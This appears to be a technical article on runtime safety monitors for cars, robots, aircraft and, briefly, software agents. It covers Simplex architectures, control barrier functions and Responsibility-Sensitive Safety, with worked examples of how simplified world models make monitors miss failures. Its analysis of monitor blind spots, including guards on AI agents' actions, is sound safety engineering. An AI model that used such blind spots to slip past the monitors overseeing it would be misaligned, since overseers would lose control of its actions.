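# Safety monitors built on simplified world models and the failures they miss

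## Monitors, previews and safety checks that run on simplified models

A safety monitor is a component that watches a running system and raises an alarm or intervenes when it predicts or detects danger. Cars, aircraft and factory robots have monitors, as do, more recently, the software agents that browse, file and pay on a user's behalf. Monitors that make predictions usually use a simplified model of the world, which leaves out known details so that a check can finish in time. For example, engineers often leave out the fact that tyres slip on wet roads and that pedestrians change direction. Some of these omissions are harmless, but others let a monitor report that a system is safe when a crash is already unavoidable.

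### Three everyday checks

The most familiar monitor is a car's automatic emergency braking. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, required the system on new light vehicles in a 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The rule describes sensors that detect an imminent crash and a mechanism that applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver brakes too gently. Many such systems reduce the scene to one number, the time to collision, which *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) defines as the time until two vehicles collide if both keep the same course and speed. For a stationary obstacle, this is distance divided by speed, so an obstacle 30 m ahead of a car at 15 m/s is two seconds away. When the number drops below a threshold, the car warns the driver or brakes.

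A robot arm's collision check is a preview, a prediction of what a proposed action will do that a person sees or a program scores before the action happens. Planning software steps a geometric model of the arm along the proposed path and tests at each step whether any part of the arm overlaps a shape in a stored map of the workspace. If nothing overlaps, the arm moves. The map is only as current as the last camera image that went into it. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, gives the example of a grasp planned from an outdated position estimate, which becomes unsafe when a hand enters the workspace.

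Software agents need something similar. An agent proposes its next action, such as deleting a folder or submitting a payment form, and a guard estimates the consequences before the computer executes it. A guard that replaces or adjusts unsafe commands and passes safe ones unchanged is called a safety filter. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) describes such a filter in control engineering terms. A monitor scores the proposed action, a fallback policy supplies a recovery action, and an intervention rule substitutes the recovery action when the score is bad. According to the paper, most existing guards for language models have only the monitor, so they can detect a bad action but cannot supply a safer one.

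The three terms overlap a good deal. Emergency braking overrides the driver, so it is also a kind of filter, and many filters rely on a preview. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides the monitors inside safety filters into value-based monitors, which score a situation with a precomputed function, and rollout-based monitors, which simulate ahead. Engineers use various safety filters in driving, flight and walking robots (*Safety with Agency*, 2025).

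### Why the models are small

A safety check has to finish before the action it checks. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a second braking channel designed for hardware as cheap as a microcontroller. In the paper's simulations, the channel makes a new braking decision at every laser scan, ten times a second. At 30 km/h, the top of its intended speed range, the car covers 0.83 m between scans.

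Adding detail to a model quickly increases the computation needed to check it. Some of the most thorough methods lay a grid over every possible state of the machine and work out, for each cell, whether the machine can still avoid harm. Gao and colleagues point out that the computation these methods need grows exponentially with the number of variables. With a hundred grid points per variable, a model with only position and speed has ten thousand cells, while one with six variables has a trillion.

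A small model is also easier to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains the reasoning behind runtime assurance, which makes an untrusted controller safe by monitoring it in operation and overriding it when needed. The safety mechanism has no performance goals to meet, so it is generally easier to prove things about than the main controller. Engineers also don't have to repeat the proof each time they change the main controller. The Simplex architecture, which pairs an untrusted controller with a simpler trusted backup, is based on the same reasoning. This reasoning matters most when the main controller is a large neural network that nobody can verify directly.

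The remaining reason is independence, since a second check that shares the main system's mistakes adds little. Pan and colleagues therefore gave their channel its own laser sensor and decision rules, and the ability to brake the car itself. The channel is still not fully independent, because it takes the planned path from the main system and monitors only the strip of road along that path. If the car strays from the path, the channel is no longer checking the road the car is actually driving on.

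Simplified models make safety monitors faster and let designers prove safety guarantees, but Hobbs and colleagues state that those guarantees no longer hold when the real machine differs significantly from the model.

### What the models leave out

The most common simplification is coarse physics. The check treats a car as a point with a speed and one fixed braking rate, and ignores its tyres, load and brake lag.

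The constant-velocity assumption is that other people and vehicles will keep their present speed and direction. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, used it on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Their check computes the region the car could reach under the proposed command, then projects the opponent's region by assuming that the opponent holds its course for a short time. If the two regions overlap, a safety controller takes control of the car.

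The robot arm with its stored map relies on the frozen-world assumption that the surroundings do not change or react between the start of the check and the end of the action. A guard that approves an agent's click on a web page relies on the same assumption about the page.

Every check also has a horizon, which is how far ahead it looks, in time or in steps. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it passes a check for collisions at the present moment, but it is certain to crash. An action that breaks no rule now can make failure unavoidable later, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. The horizon therefore has to be at least as long as the machine needs to avoid the failure.

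Finally, the model has few variables. A braking check based on distance and closing speed leaves out road grip. Gao and colleagues mention a robot that grasps the wrong cup even though its sensors work and its data is current, so a system-health monitor detects no fault. These omissions, and errors that the monitor shares with the main controller, produce six classes of failure.

### Missed failures and false alarms

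A monitor misses a failure when it does not report a danger, and raises a false alarm when it reports a danger that does not exist. False alarms are hard to count because, when a car brakes hard and no crash follows, the alarm may have been false or may have prevented one. Gao and colleagues warn against counting a prevented failure as a false alarm. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem in simulation by running each encounter a second time without braking and labelling it dangerous only if the two bodies collided.

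If the model stays fixed, a designer can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. One of that system's braking rules requires three urgent scans in a row, so that a single noisy measurement does not stop the car. Waiting for the third scan delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels about 1.7 m.

Carmakers have historically put a strong priority on avoiding false alarms. *Vision Zero* (2019) reported that existing emergency-braking systems had an extremely low rate of false alarms and, as a result, a much higher rate of missed failures. Carmakers have a decent safety reason for this priority as well as a commercial one, since a car that brakes for nothing may cause a rear-end crash. The US rule therefore includes two false-alarm tests. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches at roadworks.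 In the other, it passes between two stationary vehicles 4.5 m apart. The system may add no more than 0.25 g of braking in either test. NHTSA describes the tests as a baseline that falls well short of covering real roads.

Manufacturers objected that the rule's main requirement, no contact with the vehicle ahead in the test scenarios, would force systems to brake before there was any real risk of a crash. Honda gave the example of a car parked on the right-hand side of a road that curves left. The parked car is straight ahead of the sensor but nowhere near the vehicle's path. NHTSA replied that a system able to detect the shape of the road would not brake there. That seems right as far as it goes, because the false alarm comes from a model in which the road runs straight, and a better model removes it without loosening the threshold. It is less clear whether carmakers can supply better models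 on schedule. In a press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031, saying the technology had progressed less than expected, and asked for data on false-positive braking.

### Allowing for too much and allowing for too little

Suppose a check approves an action only when its model predicts no harmful outcome. If the model includes every outcome that can really happen, plus some that cannot, then any approved action is safe, and the check's only mistakes are false alarms about harms that cannot happen. If the model leaves out a harmful outcome that can happen, the check can miss it and approve the action, and running the same check more carefully will not find the failure.

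Whether a safety check misses collisions has little to do with how crude its model is. A fat cylinder that encloses a robot arm leaves out nearly all the detail of the arm's shape, but any path that is clear for the cylinder is also clear for the arm. A check that uses the cylinder will reject some gaps the arm would have fitted through. A thin line down the middle of the arm is just as simple, but a check that uses it will approve paths on which the elbow hits a shelf.

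Allowing for more possibilities is only useful up to a point. Musau and colleagues repeat an observation from earlier work on such systems that a safe switching rule is easy to design, because it can always choose the safety controller. But the car may then never do its job. Their own check mixes the two kinds of model. It allows for a whole region of positions for the racing car itself but doesn't account for the opponent swerving.

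A single crude shape can err in both directions too. On a tight turn, a parallelogram laid over the road ahead is too narrow at the outer edge of the car's path, where the bodywork swings wide, and may be too wide elsewhere, where it takes in kerbs and parked cars. Pan and colleagues measured the first of these errors in simulation. They placed a cylinder at the outer edge of the car's path and drove at it at up to 30 km/h, on a straight road and on curves with radii from 6 to 26 m. The parallelogram check detected the cylinder in every trial, but the car still hit it in 36.1% of them, often because it was already too close to stop when the check detected the cylinder. Counting detections alone would have missed this failure. A narrower strip traced from the two rear corners of the car missed the cylinder entirely in 57.74% of trials. With an envelope built from all four corners, the check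 detected the cylinder every time and the car never hit it. The parallelogram was nearly as good as the envelope on gentle curves, so the danger of this simplification depends on the road.

### A worked stopping distance

A car travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, where *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the constant deceleration. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with no delay and 6 m/s² of braking, it stops in 18.75 m. On a wet road, braking might fall to 4 m/s² and the delay might be half a second. The car then needs 35.6 m to stop, 7.5 m before it starts to slow and 28.1 m while braking. The middle row below assumes braking at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds, as in a driver model in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* that is based on a UN regulation for automated driving.

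| Braking and delay | Distance to stop from 15 m/s | Speed on reaching an obstacle 20 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s², no delay | 18.75 m | stops short |
| 6 m/s², 0.35 s | 24.0 m | 25 km/h |
| 4 m/s², 0.5 s | 35.6 m | 40 km/h |

A check that uses the first row approves a 20 m gap, but on the wet road the car reaches the obstacle at 40 km/h. The check misses the same kind of failure at every gap between 18.75 and 35.6 m. If the check uses the wet-road figures instead and the car is on a dry road with prompt brakes, it gives false alarms over the same range, rejecting gaps in which the car could have stopped.

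Real thresholds fall inside this band. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) gives two seconds as the usual time to collision at which emergency braking starts. At 15 m/s that is 30 m, which is more than enough on the dry road but 5.6 m too short on the wet one. The natural fix is to raise the threshold as grip falls, as a variant described in the same paper does, but this requires an estimate of the available grip. NHTSA concedes that sensors often cannot readily measure conditions such as sand or gravel on the road. A designer without that estimate can always assume poor grip and accept false alarms, or assume good grip and miss failures when it rains.

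Pan and colleagues use the same formula with a safety buffer added, and set the available braking at 7.5 m/s². They tested the braking rule on a simulated car that also brakes at up to 7.5 m/s², so their results don't cover roads that allow less braking. At 30 km/h, a drop to 4 m/s² would increase the braking part of the distance from 4.6 to 8.7 m.

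## Proofs that a simplified model can keep a system safe

When the assumptions behind a simple check are right, engineers can prove, rather than only test, that a system obeying it never reaches a dangerous state, even if the main controller is too complex to verify.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

In his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", the computer scientist Lui Sha made the best-known case that a simplified model can keep a system safe. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes the idea as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

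Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* uses sorting as an example. Suppose engineers can verify bubble sort, which is slow, but not a faster, more complicated program. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, and they give it a time limit. When it finishes, a short routine checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong or time runs out, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person sorted the list in its place.

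Machines are harder to check than lists because often nobody can tell whether a command is right. Sha therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still stabilise the machine after the command. In his example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight-control software is complex, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. When the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

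For the same development effort, a full program with a simple backup can also be more reliable than three full versions that take a majority vote. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on Sha's, models the chance that a program runs for a time *t* without failing as e^(−*kCt*/*E*), where *C* is its complexity, *E* is the effort put into it and *k* is a constant. Under this model, a program with a mean time to failure of ten years has a 90.5% chance of getting through one year. If the team divides the same effort equally among three versions and takes a majority vote, the chance falls to 83.3%. If the team instead divides the effort equally between the full program and a backup one-tenth as complex, the chance that at least one of them still works after a year is 99.6%.

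These figures assume that the programs fail independently and that the switch between them never fails. The formula is a simple function that fits the slides' premises (more complex programs have more bugs, and the last few bugs are the hardest to find), and it wasn't derived from failure records. Still, it seems right that a team with a fixed budget gets more from one small program it can finish checking than from several large ones it can't.

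### The switching rule and the recoverable set

In the Simplex architecture, switching logic determines when the formally verified backup takes over. This logic relies on the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can still keep the system safe (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025, *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*).

For a car approaching a wall, with full braking as the backup, the recoverable set contains every combination of distance and speed from which the car can stop in time. If the brakes act promptly and slow the car at 6 m/s², a car 20 m from the wall at 15 m/s is in the set because it stops in 18.75 m. At 16 m/s it would need 21.3 m, so it is outside the set.

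Engineers compute the set in advance, from a model of the machine and the backup controller. While the system runs, the switching logic repeats a short cycle:

1. It reads the machine's state and the command that the main controller proposes.
2. It works out where the machine could be by the next check if it carried out that command.
3. If all of those states are in the recoverable set, it passes the command on.
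4. If any of them is not, it gives control to the backup.

The proof is by induction. The machine starts in the recoverable set. In each cycle, it either stays in the set or switches to the backup controller while still inside it, and the backup is safe from every state in the set. The proof doesn't depend on how the main controller chooses its commands, so that controller could be a neural network or a random number generator.

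The look-ahead in step 2 matters because the logic checks the machine only at intervals. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, proves a general form of the switching rule in a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, and applies it to drones. In one example, two drones fly straight at each other, each at a speed of at most *V*. The backup moves one of them sideways with acceleration *A* until they are a distance *D* apart. The main controller may stay in charge only while the gap ahead exceeds *D* + 2*V*(τ + √(2*D*/*A*)), where τ is the longest time between checks. The proof also requires τ to be under five seconds. With *D* = 25 m, *V* = 15 m/s and *A* = 2 m/s², the threshold is 175 m for a monitor that checks continuously and 190 m for one that checks every half second. Leaving τ out of the rule would let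 the half-second monitor switch up to 15 m too late.

In practice, the recoverable set is hard to obtain. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that many papers on Simplex, including the original ones, assume that someone has already supplied a verified backup and a correct switching rule. They write that skipping the verification forfeits all the safety guarantees. Even with verification, the proven set is smaller than the true one, because verification tools enclose the machine's possible futures in simple shapes that are slightly too big, and the excess accumulates. The system remains safe, but the backup takes over when it doesn't need to. To reduce these unnecessary switches, their software tries after each switch to prove that the backup would also have been safe from the state the main controller was heading for. If it succeeds, it adds that state to the set.

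### Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need to verify the backup controller beforehand. Their decision module always holds one complete backup plan that it has already checked. The plan is a sequence of commands, and the machine can safely repeat the last one forever. At each step:

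1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a new plan that begins with this command and continues with commands of its own.
3. The decision module simulates the new plan. If the plan is safe, now and forever after, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, or the simulation does not finish in time, the module keeps the stored plan.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module deletes that command from it.

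Suppose a car's stored plan is to brake for two steps and then stay stopped, and the main controller proposes accelerating. The backup controller makes a new plan to accelerate for one step, brake for three and then stay stopped. If a simulated car following this plan stops short of the obstacle, the real car accelerates, and the rest of the new plan replaces the stored one. If the simulated car hits the obstacle, the real car starts braking under the old plan.

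The safety proof is again an induction. The module only ever replaces one permanently safe plan with another, so the machine always has a safe plan, even if both controllers are faulty. A module that rejected everything would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. By this theorem, the machine carries out every command from the main controller if each command leaves a safe plan available, the backup controller always finds such a plan, and the module always accepts it.

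A simulation has to end, so the module needs an extra check to establish that the system stays safe forever after. For a group of ground robots, it checks that after the last command the robots coast along straight lines that never cross. For aircraft, it checks that all are flying nearly level and that every pair has been moving apart for several seconds.

In the hardest simulation, fifteen F-16s fly towards the centre of a circle 90,000 ft across. Collision-avoidance neural networks on their own allowed two aircraft to collide. With Black-Box Simplex, the closest pair stayed 1,500.5 ft apart, where the minimum allowed was 1,500 ft. The architecture can also be less intrusive than the controller it wraps. In a four-aircraft case where both designs were safe, the networks kept the aircraft at least 5,342 ft apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass 1,600 ft apart.

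The flight model in these runs has 16 variables per aircraft, or 240 for the group, which is far too many for a grid-based method. The method used here can handle this many because it follows one plan through the model instead of examining every state. The simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft.

Half a foot of clearance is possible because the module predicts the flight with the same model that moves the simulated aircraft. A real aircraft would deviate from the prediction, so the limit would need to include the model's error. Mehmood and colleagues show how to do this for seven robots by computing, in about two milliseconds, every position the robots could reach under bounded disturbances. They do not consider the need for an accurate model a heavy burden, since conventional proofs need one too. That is fair, but their method only saves engineers from verifying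 the backup controller, and they still have to show that the model is good enough.

### Control barrier functions

Another approach describes the safe states with a formula and turns the formula into a limit on each command. Let *h* be a function of the machine's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (2023) roughly defines *h* as a control barrier function if, in every safe state, at least one available command keeps *h* from falling too fast. The permitted rate of fall shrinks with *h* and reaches zero at the edge of the set of safe states, where *h* is zero, so a machine whose controller always obeys the limit never leaves the set. In the simplest version, the limit is *h*′ ≥ −α*h*, where *h*′ is the rate of change of *h* and α is a positive constant.

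A safety filter based on this rule replaces any command that breaks the inequality with the nearest one that satisfies it. *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (Molnar, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot near a round obstacle, where *h* is the robot's distance from the obstacle's edge. The filter removes only the excess speed towards the obstacle and leaves sideways motion unchanged.

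With a wall, *h* is the distance *d* to the wall, and the rule limits the robot's approach speed to α*d*. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 m/s from 2 m away and at 0.5 m/s from half a metre away. A robot that starts 2 m away and follows the limit exactly is 27 cm from the wall after two seconds and 4 cm after four, and never touches it.

This caution reduces performance somewhat. To follow the limit at speed *v*, a robot has to decelerate at α*v*, so α can be at most its available braking divided by its speed. For a car at 15 m/s with 6 m/s² of braking, α can be at most 0.4 per second. At that value, the filter starts slowing the car 37.5 m from the wall, twice the 18.75 m the car needs to stop under full braking.

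### From the reduced-order model to the real machine

The wall filter uses a reduced-order model with one variable, distance, and assumes the robot can set its speed instantly. The full-order model includes the motors and the robot's inertia, so the real speed lags behind the command. Molnar and colleagues proved that safety can still carry over from the reduced-order model to the full-order one. *Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms* (Ames, Moeller and colleagues, 2026) states the result more generally and shows that it also follows from category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures compose.

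The theorem uses *h* and α as above, along with three new quantities:

- *V* measures the tracking error, which is the difference between the real velocity and the commanded one. It is never negative, and it can be zero only when the error is zero.
- λ is the rate at which the error shrinks. The theorem assumes that *V*′ ≤ −λ*V* at all times.
- γ is a positive constant for how much damage an error can do. The theorem assumes that *h*′ ≥ −α*h* − γ*V*, so an error can make *h* fall faster than the filter intended, but only by γ*V*.

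If λ is greater than α, and (λ−α)*h* − γ*V* ≥ 0 at the start, then *h* never becomes negative and the real machine stays safe.

The proof uses the starting quantity, *H* = (λ−α)*h* − γ*V*. Substituting the two assumed limits gives *H*′ ≥ (λ−α)(−α*h* − γ*V*) + γλ*V*, which simplifies to *H*′ ≥ −α*H*. So *H* obeys the same kind of limit that *h* obeyed in the simple model, and if it starts at zero or above, it stays there. Since γ*V* is never negative, *h* cannot be negative either. In effect, *H* is a barrier function for the full machine, and the designer gets it without working with the full machine's equations.

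The condition λ > α means the robot corrects its speed faster than the filter lets it approach the danger. The starting condition requires a robot with a larger error to start further from the danger. In the wall example, *V* can be the size of the speed error and γ can be 1, so the robot's initial speed may exceed the commanded speed by at most (λ−α)*d*. With α = 1 and λ = 2 per second, a robot 2 m from the wall has a commanded speed of 2 m/s and may start at up to 4 m/s. If it starts at 5 m/s, it hits the wall after 1.1 seconds, even though its error shrinks exactly as the theorem assumes.

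### A crash in which the filter approved every command

Now suppose the robot starts 2 m from the wall at the commanded speed of 2 m/s, again with α = 1 and λ = 2. The theorem seems to apply, because the error is zero, λ is greater than α, and (λ−α)*h* − γ*V* is 2, which is positive.

Suppose the robot has a speed controller that sets its acceleration to λ times the error, which is the commanded speed minus the real speed. The distance then follows *d* = 2e^(−*t*) cos *t*. It reaches zero after 1.57 seconds, when the robot hits the wall at about 0.42 m/s. The filter allowed every command along the way, and the command at the moment of impact was to stand still.

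The premise *V*′ ≤ −λ*V* failed. If it held, an error that starts at zero would stay at zero. In this run the error grows to 0.64 m/s within the first 0.8 seconds, because the commanded speed keeps falling as the robot gets closer and the controller starts to brake only once the robot is already going too fast. The robot does approach a constant speed command at the rate λ = 2, but the theorem requires the error to shrink at that rate even while the command is changing.

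There are several ways to prevent the crash. In each row below, the robot starts 2 m away at the speed first commanded.

| Speed controller | α (per second) | λ (per second) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the error only | 1 | 2 | hits at 0.42 m/s after 1.57 s |
| Corrects the error only | 1 | 3 | hits at 0.05 m/s after 2.42 s |
| Corrects the error only | 1 | 4 | never hits |
| Corrects the error only | 0.5 | 2 | never hits |
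| Also brakes in step with the falling command | 1 | 2 | never hits |
| Corrects the error only, with commands lowered by 0.2 m/s | 1 | 2 | comes within 8 cm, never hits |

A controller that only corrects the error needs λ to be at least four times α, although a careless reading of the theorem would suggest that any λ above α is enough. The lower threshold is correct for the controller that brakes in step with the command, because that controller satisfies the theorem's premise as written.

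A simulation by Molnar and colleagues fits the same pattern. The robot used a basic controller with a gain of 1 per second to steer around two obstacles. It stayed safe with α at 0.1 and 0.2 but violated the safety limit at 0.5 and 1. Anyone who took the gain for λ would have expected 0.5 to be safe. The factor of four puts the limit on α at 0.25, between the safe and unsafe runs, though that figure strictly applies only to driving straight at a wall. Molnar and colleagues advise starting with α near zero and increasing it gradually. This is sensible, but a designer who does this relies on the trials at least as much as on the proof.

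### Proofs with weaker premises

The premise of exponential tracking with no remaining error "never holds in practice", according to *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2024). Even where it nearly holds, designers may not know the rate λ. Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, note that λ is often unavailable for a robot's built-in velocity controller. They estimate it from data with a neural network and allow for the chance that the estimate is wrong, so their guarantee is probabilistic. Liu and Mallada (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions*, add that no systematic way to construct *V* is known except for fully actuated machines, which can accelerate in every direction in which they can move. Many walking robots and drones are not fully actuated.

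The theorem is still useful because researchers have proved versions with weaker premises. Liu and Mallada allow the error to grow temporarily, as long as it keeps returning below a shrinking bound within a fixed time. Molnar and colleagues cover disturbances that keep the error from vanishing. The robot then stays inside a slightly larger set than the intended one, and a designer who knows the size of the disturbance can add a matching margin around the obstacles. Molnar's team also ran their filter on a flying drone and a walking four-legged robot.

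*Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) covers the case closest to the wall crash. It divides the machine into a slow part, such as an arm's position, and a fast part, such as the current in its motors. The fast part has to settle quickly only when the slow part and the command are held still, a property the wall robot did have. In exchange, the filter must keep a fixed margin η, so that *h*′ ≥ −α*h* + η in the simple model, and the fast part must be fast enough. The last row of the table uses such a margin. With η = 0.2 m/s, the robot aims to stop 20 cm from the wall, overshoots to 8 cm and settles back.

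Di Gregorio and colleagues also prove that the set of certified starting states grows as the fast part gets faster, and in the limit matches the full set certified under the simple model. They checked the method in simulations of a two-joint arm with motor dynamics and a six-joint industrial arm. This is probably the most useful form of the result for designers, because they can test its premise on a bench and see how much margin it requires. They still have to establish how fast the fast part must be in their own machine.

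### A safe following distance

For traffic, where obstacles move, the best-known proof of this kind concerns Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) presented the rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a proof because test driving cannot establish that a car is safe. They estimated that showing a car causes at most one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

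They also accept that no car can be absolutely safe, since a car boxed in on all sides can't avoid another car that swerves into it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident and allows for reasonable mistakes by others.

When one car follows another, the rule sets a minimum gap, which *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives as

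*v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* is the speed of the car ahead. The gap must be big enough for the rear car to stop behind the car ahead, even if the car ahead suddenly brakes at *B*, its maximum braking, and the rear car keeps accelerating at *a* for its whole response time ρ, then brakes at only *b*. While the gap is larger than this, both cars may drive as they like within their acceleration and braking limits. Once it is smaller, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder.

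Responsibility-Sensitive Safety sets a minimum gap between two cars by assuming that the car ahead may brake suddenly, up to a stated limit. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the car ahead brakes at the assumed limit of 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s². The rear car travels 139.41 m before stopping and the car ahead travels 56.25 m, so the minimum gap is 83.2 m. A time-to-collision monitor would raise no alarm even at a gap of 5 m, because under its constant-velocity assumption two cars at the same speed never meet.

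*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) uses a theorem prover to prove that cars obeying the rule in a single lane do not collide. The key step is to show that the rear car's possible stopping point is always behind that of the car ahead. The proof covers every controller that follows the rule. The same software generates monitors that check whether real cars still move as the model assumes.

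The proof assumes that *B* is correct. If the car ahead can really brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 45 m, and the minimum gap should have been 94.4 m. A car that followed the rule and kept a gap of 83.2 m would be 11.25 m short in the worst case and would hit the stopped car at about 34 km/h. It might still stop in time, because the rule assumes that the rear car brakes at only 4 m/s², and braking at 4.4 m/s² or more would prevent the collision. But a designer who counts on this is using up the margin meant for wet roads and worn brakes.

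Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values of these parameters to discussion with regulators. They also want the rule to allow agile driving because, they argue, an overly defensive car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. Raising *B* from 8 to 10 m/s² would add 11 m to every such gap on a motorway, though in the great majority of cases the car ahead never brakes that hard.

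## Failures that a simplified check cannot detect in principle

Some omissions from a simplified world model only make it less accurate, and a safety margin can compensate for them, but others leave the monitor unable to distinguish a safe action from a fatal one.

### Three criteria for safe motion

In *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, Fraichard (2007) argues that a robot deciding how to move must consider its own dynamics, the future behaviour of the objects around it, and an infinite time horizon. He illustrates each criterion with a robot moving along a line towards an object.

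A robot moving toward a stationary object at 2 m/s, with 1 m/s² of braking, needs 2 m to stop. A check that ignores the robot's dynamics would accept a position 1 m from the object, even though the robot is certain to hit it from there.

If the object approaches at speed *w*, the robot needs a gap of at least (*v* + *w*)²/(2*a*), where *v* is its own speed and *a* its maximum braking. With *v* = 2 m/s, *a* = 1 m/s² and *w* = 1 m/s, that is 4.5 m. The robot travels 2 m in the two seconds it takes to stop, and the object also travels 2 m in that time. The object closes the remaining 0.5 m while the robot reverses until it matches the object's speed. A check that treats the object as stationary would accept a gap of 3 m, which is too small.

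A check with any finite horizon can miss a collision just after that horizon, but Fraichard allows exceptions to his criteria. If nothing else moves, a horizon equal to the robot's stopping time is enough, and the check can ignore a slow robot's dynamics.

He assumes that the robot has complete information about its surroundings, including how every object will move. Better sensors therefore can't fix a check that violates one of the criteria.

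Fraichard found that robots already working among the public violated his criteria for safe motion. Rackham, a museum guide in Toulouse, treated moving people as stationary. So did the guides Minerva, Rhino and Robox, although they accounted for their own braking. MAid, an automated wheelchair tested in the concourse of Ulm's railway station, used people's velocities to predict their movement but ignored collisions beyond a set time horizon. All of these robots operated in crowds without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard attributes this to people avoiding the robots, and suggests that collisions could have happened among blind people. He didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible, and it makes a clean record among attentive people weak evidence that a check works.

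### Inevitable collision states

*Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines an inevitable collision state as one in which the robot will eventually collide whatever it does next. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is in such a state. This definition is stricter than being outside the recoverable set, which depends on a particular backup controller, because a better backup might still save a robot that has left that set.

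LaValle's textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a small aircraft that flies into a cave of winding corridors. A crash may be unavoidable from the moment it enters, long before it touches a wall. If so, a crash is also unavoidable from any state where the aircraft can't avoid entering the cave. For a machine that can only brake, the region of inevitable collision in front of an obstacle grows with the square of the machine's speed.

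Engineers can rarely compute this region exactly. LaValle writes that there is no practical way to determine in general whether a state lies in it. Fraichard describes a program that can do this for a car-like vehicle among moving obstacles, but only if it is given their future motion. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a safety value function whose sign shows whether the robot can still avoid collision from a given state. This result applies only to the dynamics, obstacle shapes and disturbances that the designer specified.

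A monitor that checks obstacles one at a time can miss the danger they pose together. *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?* (Fraichard, 2014) considers a robot inside a trash compactor, where a moving plate will crush it unless it reaches an exit in time. If a second plate follows the first, there are positions from which the robot could escape either plate alone but not both. A monitor that considers each plate separately would approve those positions. Similarly, a driver might avoid a stopped lorry by changing lanes and a car alongside by staying in lane, but can't do both.

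### A horizon that is too short

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes at 6 m/s² without delay needs 75 m to stop. Suppose its monitor projects the car's present speed two seconds ahead, which covers 60 m. A lorry blocks the road 70 m away, and there is no room to swerve. The monitor detects nothing within 60 m and lets the car continue, although a crash is already inevitable. If the car braked at once, it would hit the lorry at 28 km/h. The monitor raises its first alarm a third of a second later, when the lorry is 60 m away, and the car hits it at 48 km/h.

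The same two-second check works well at lower speeds:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance covered by the check | Result of braking at the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 18.75 m | 30 m | stops with 11.25 m to spare |
| 24 m/s (86 km/h) | 48 m | 48 m | just stops |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 75 m | 60 m | hits at 48 km/h |
| 35 m/s (126 km/h) | 102 m | 70 m | hits at 71 km/h |

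Tests at town speeds would never reveal the fault. A record of alarms might not either, because at 30 m/s the monitor does raise an alarm before the crash. To judge whether an alarm comes in time, *Dual Stress* (2026) divides the braking a vehicle needs by the most it can produce. Once this ratio passes 1, braking alone can't prevent contact. An alarm counts as usable only if it comes at least 0.1 s before the last moment at which braking would still work. In the lorry example, the ratio is already 1.25 when the alarm sounds, so by this standard the monitor missed the failure.

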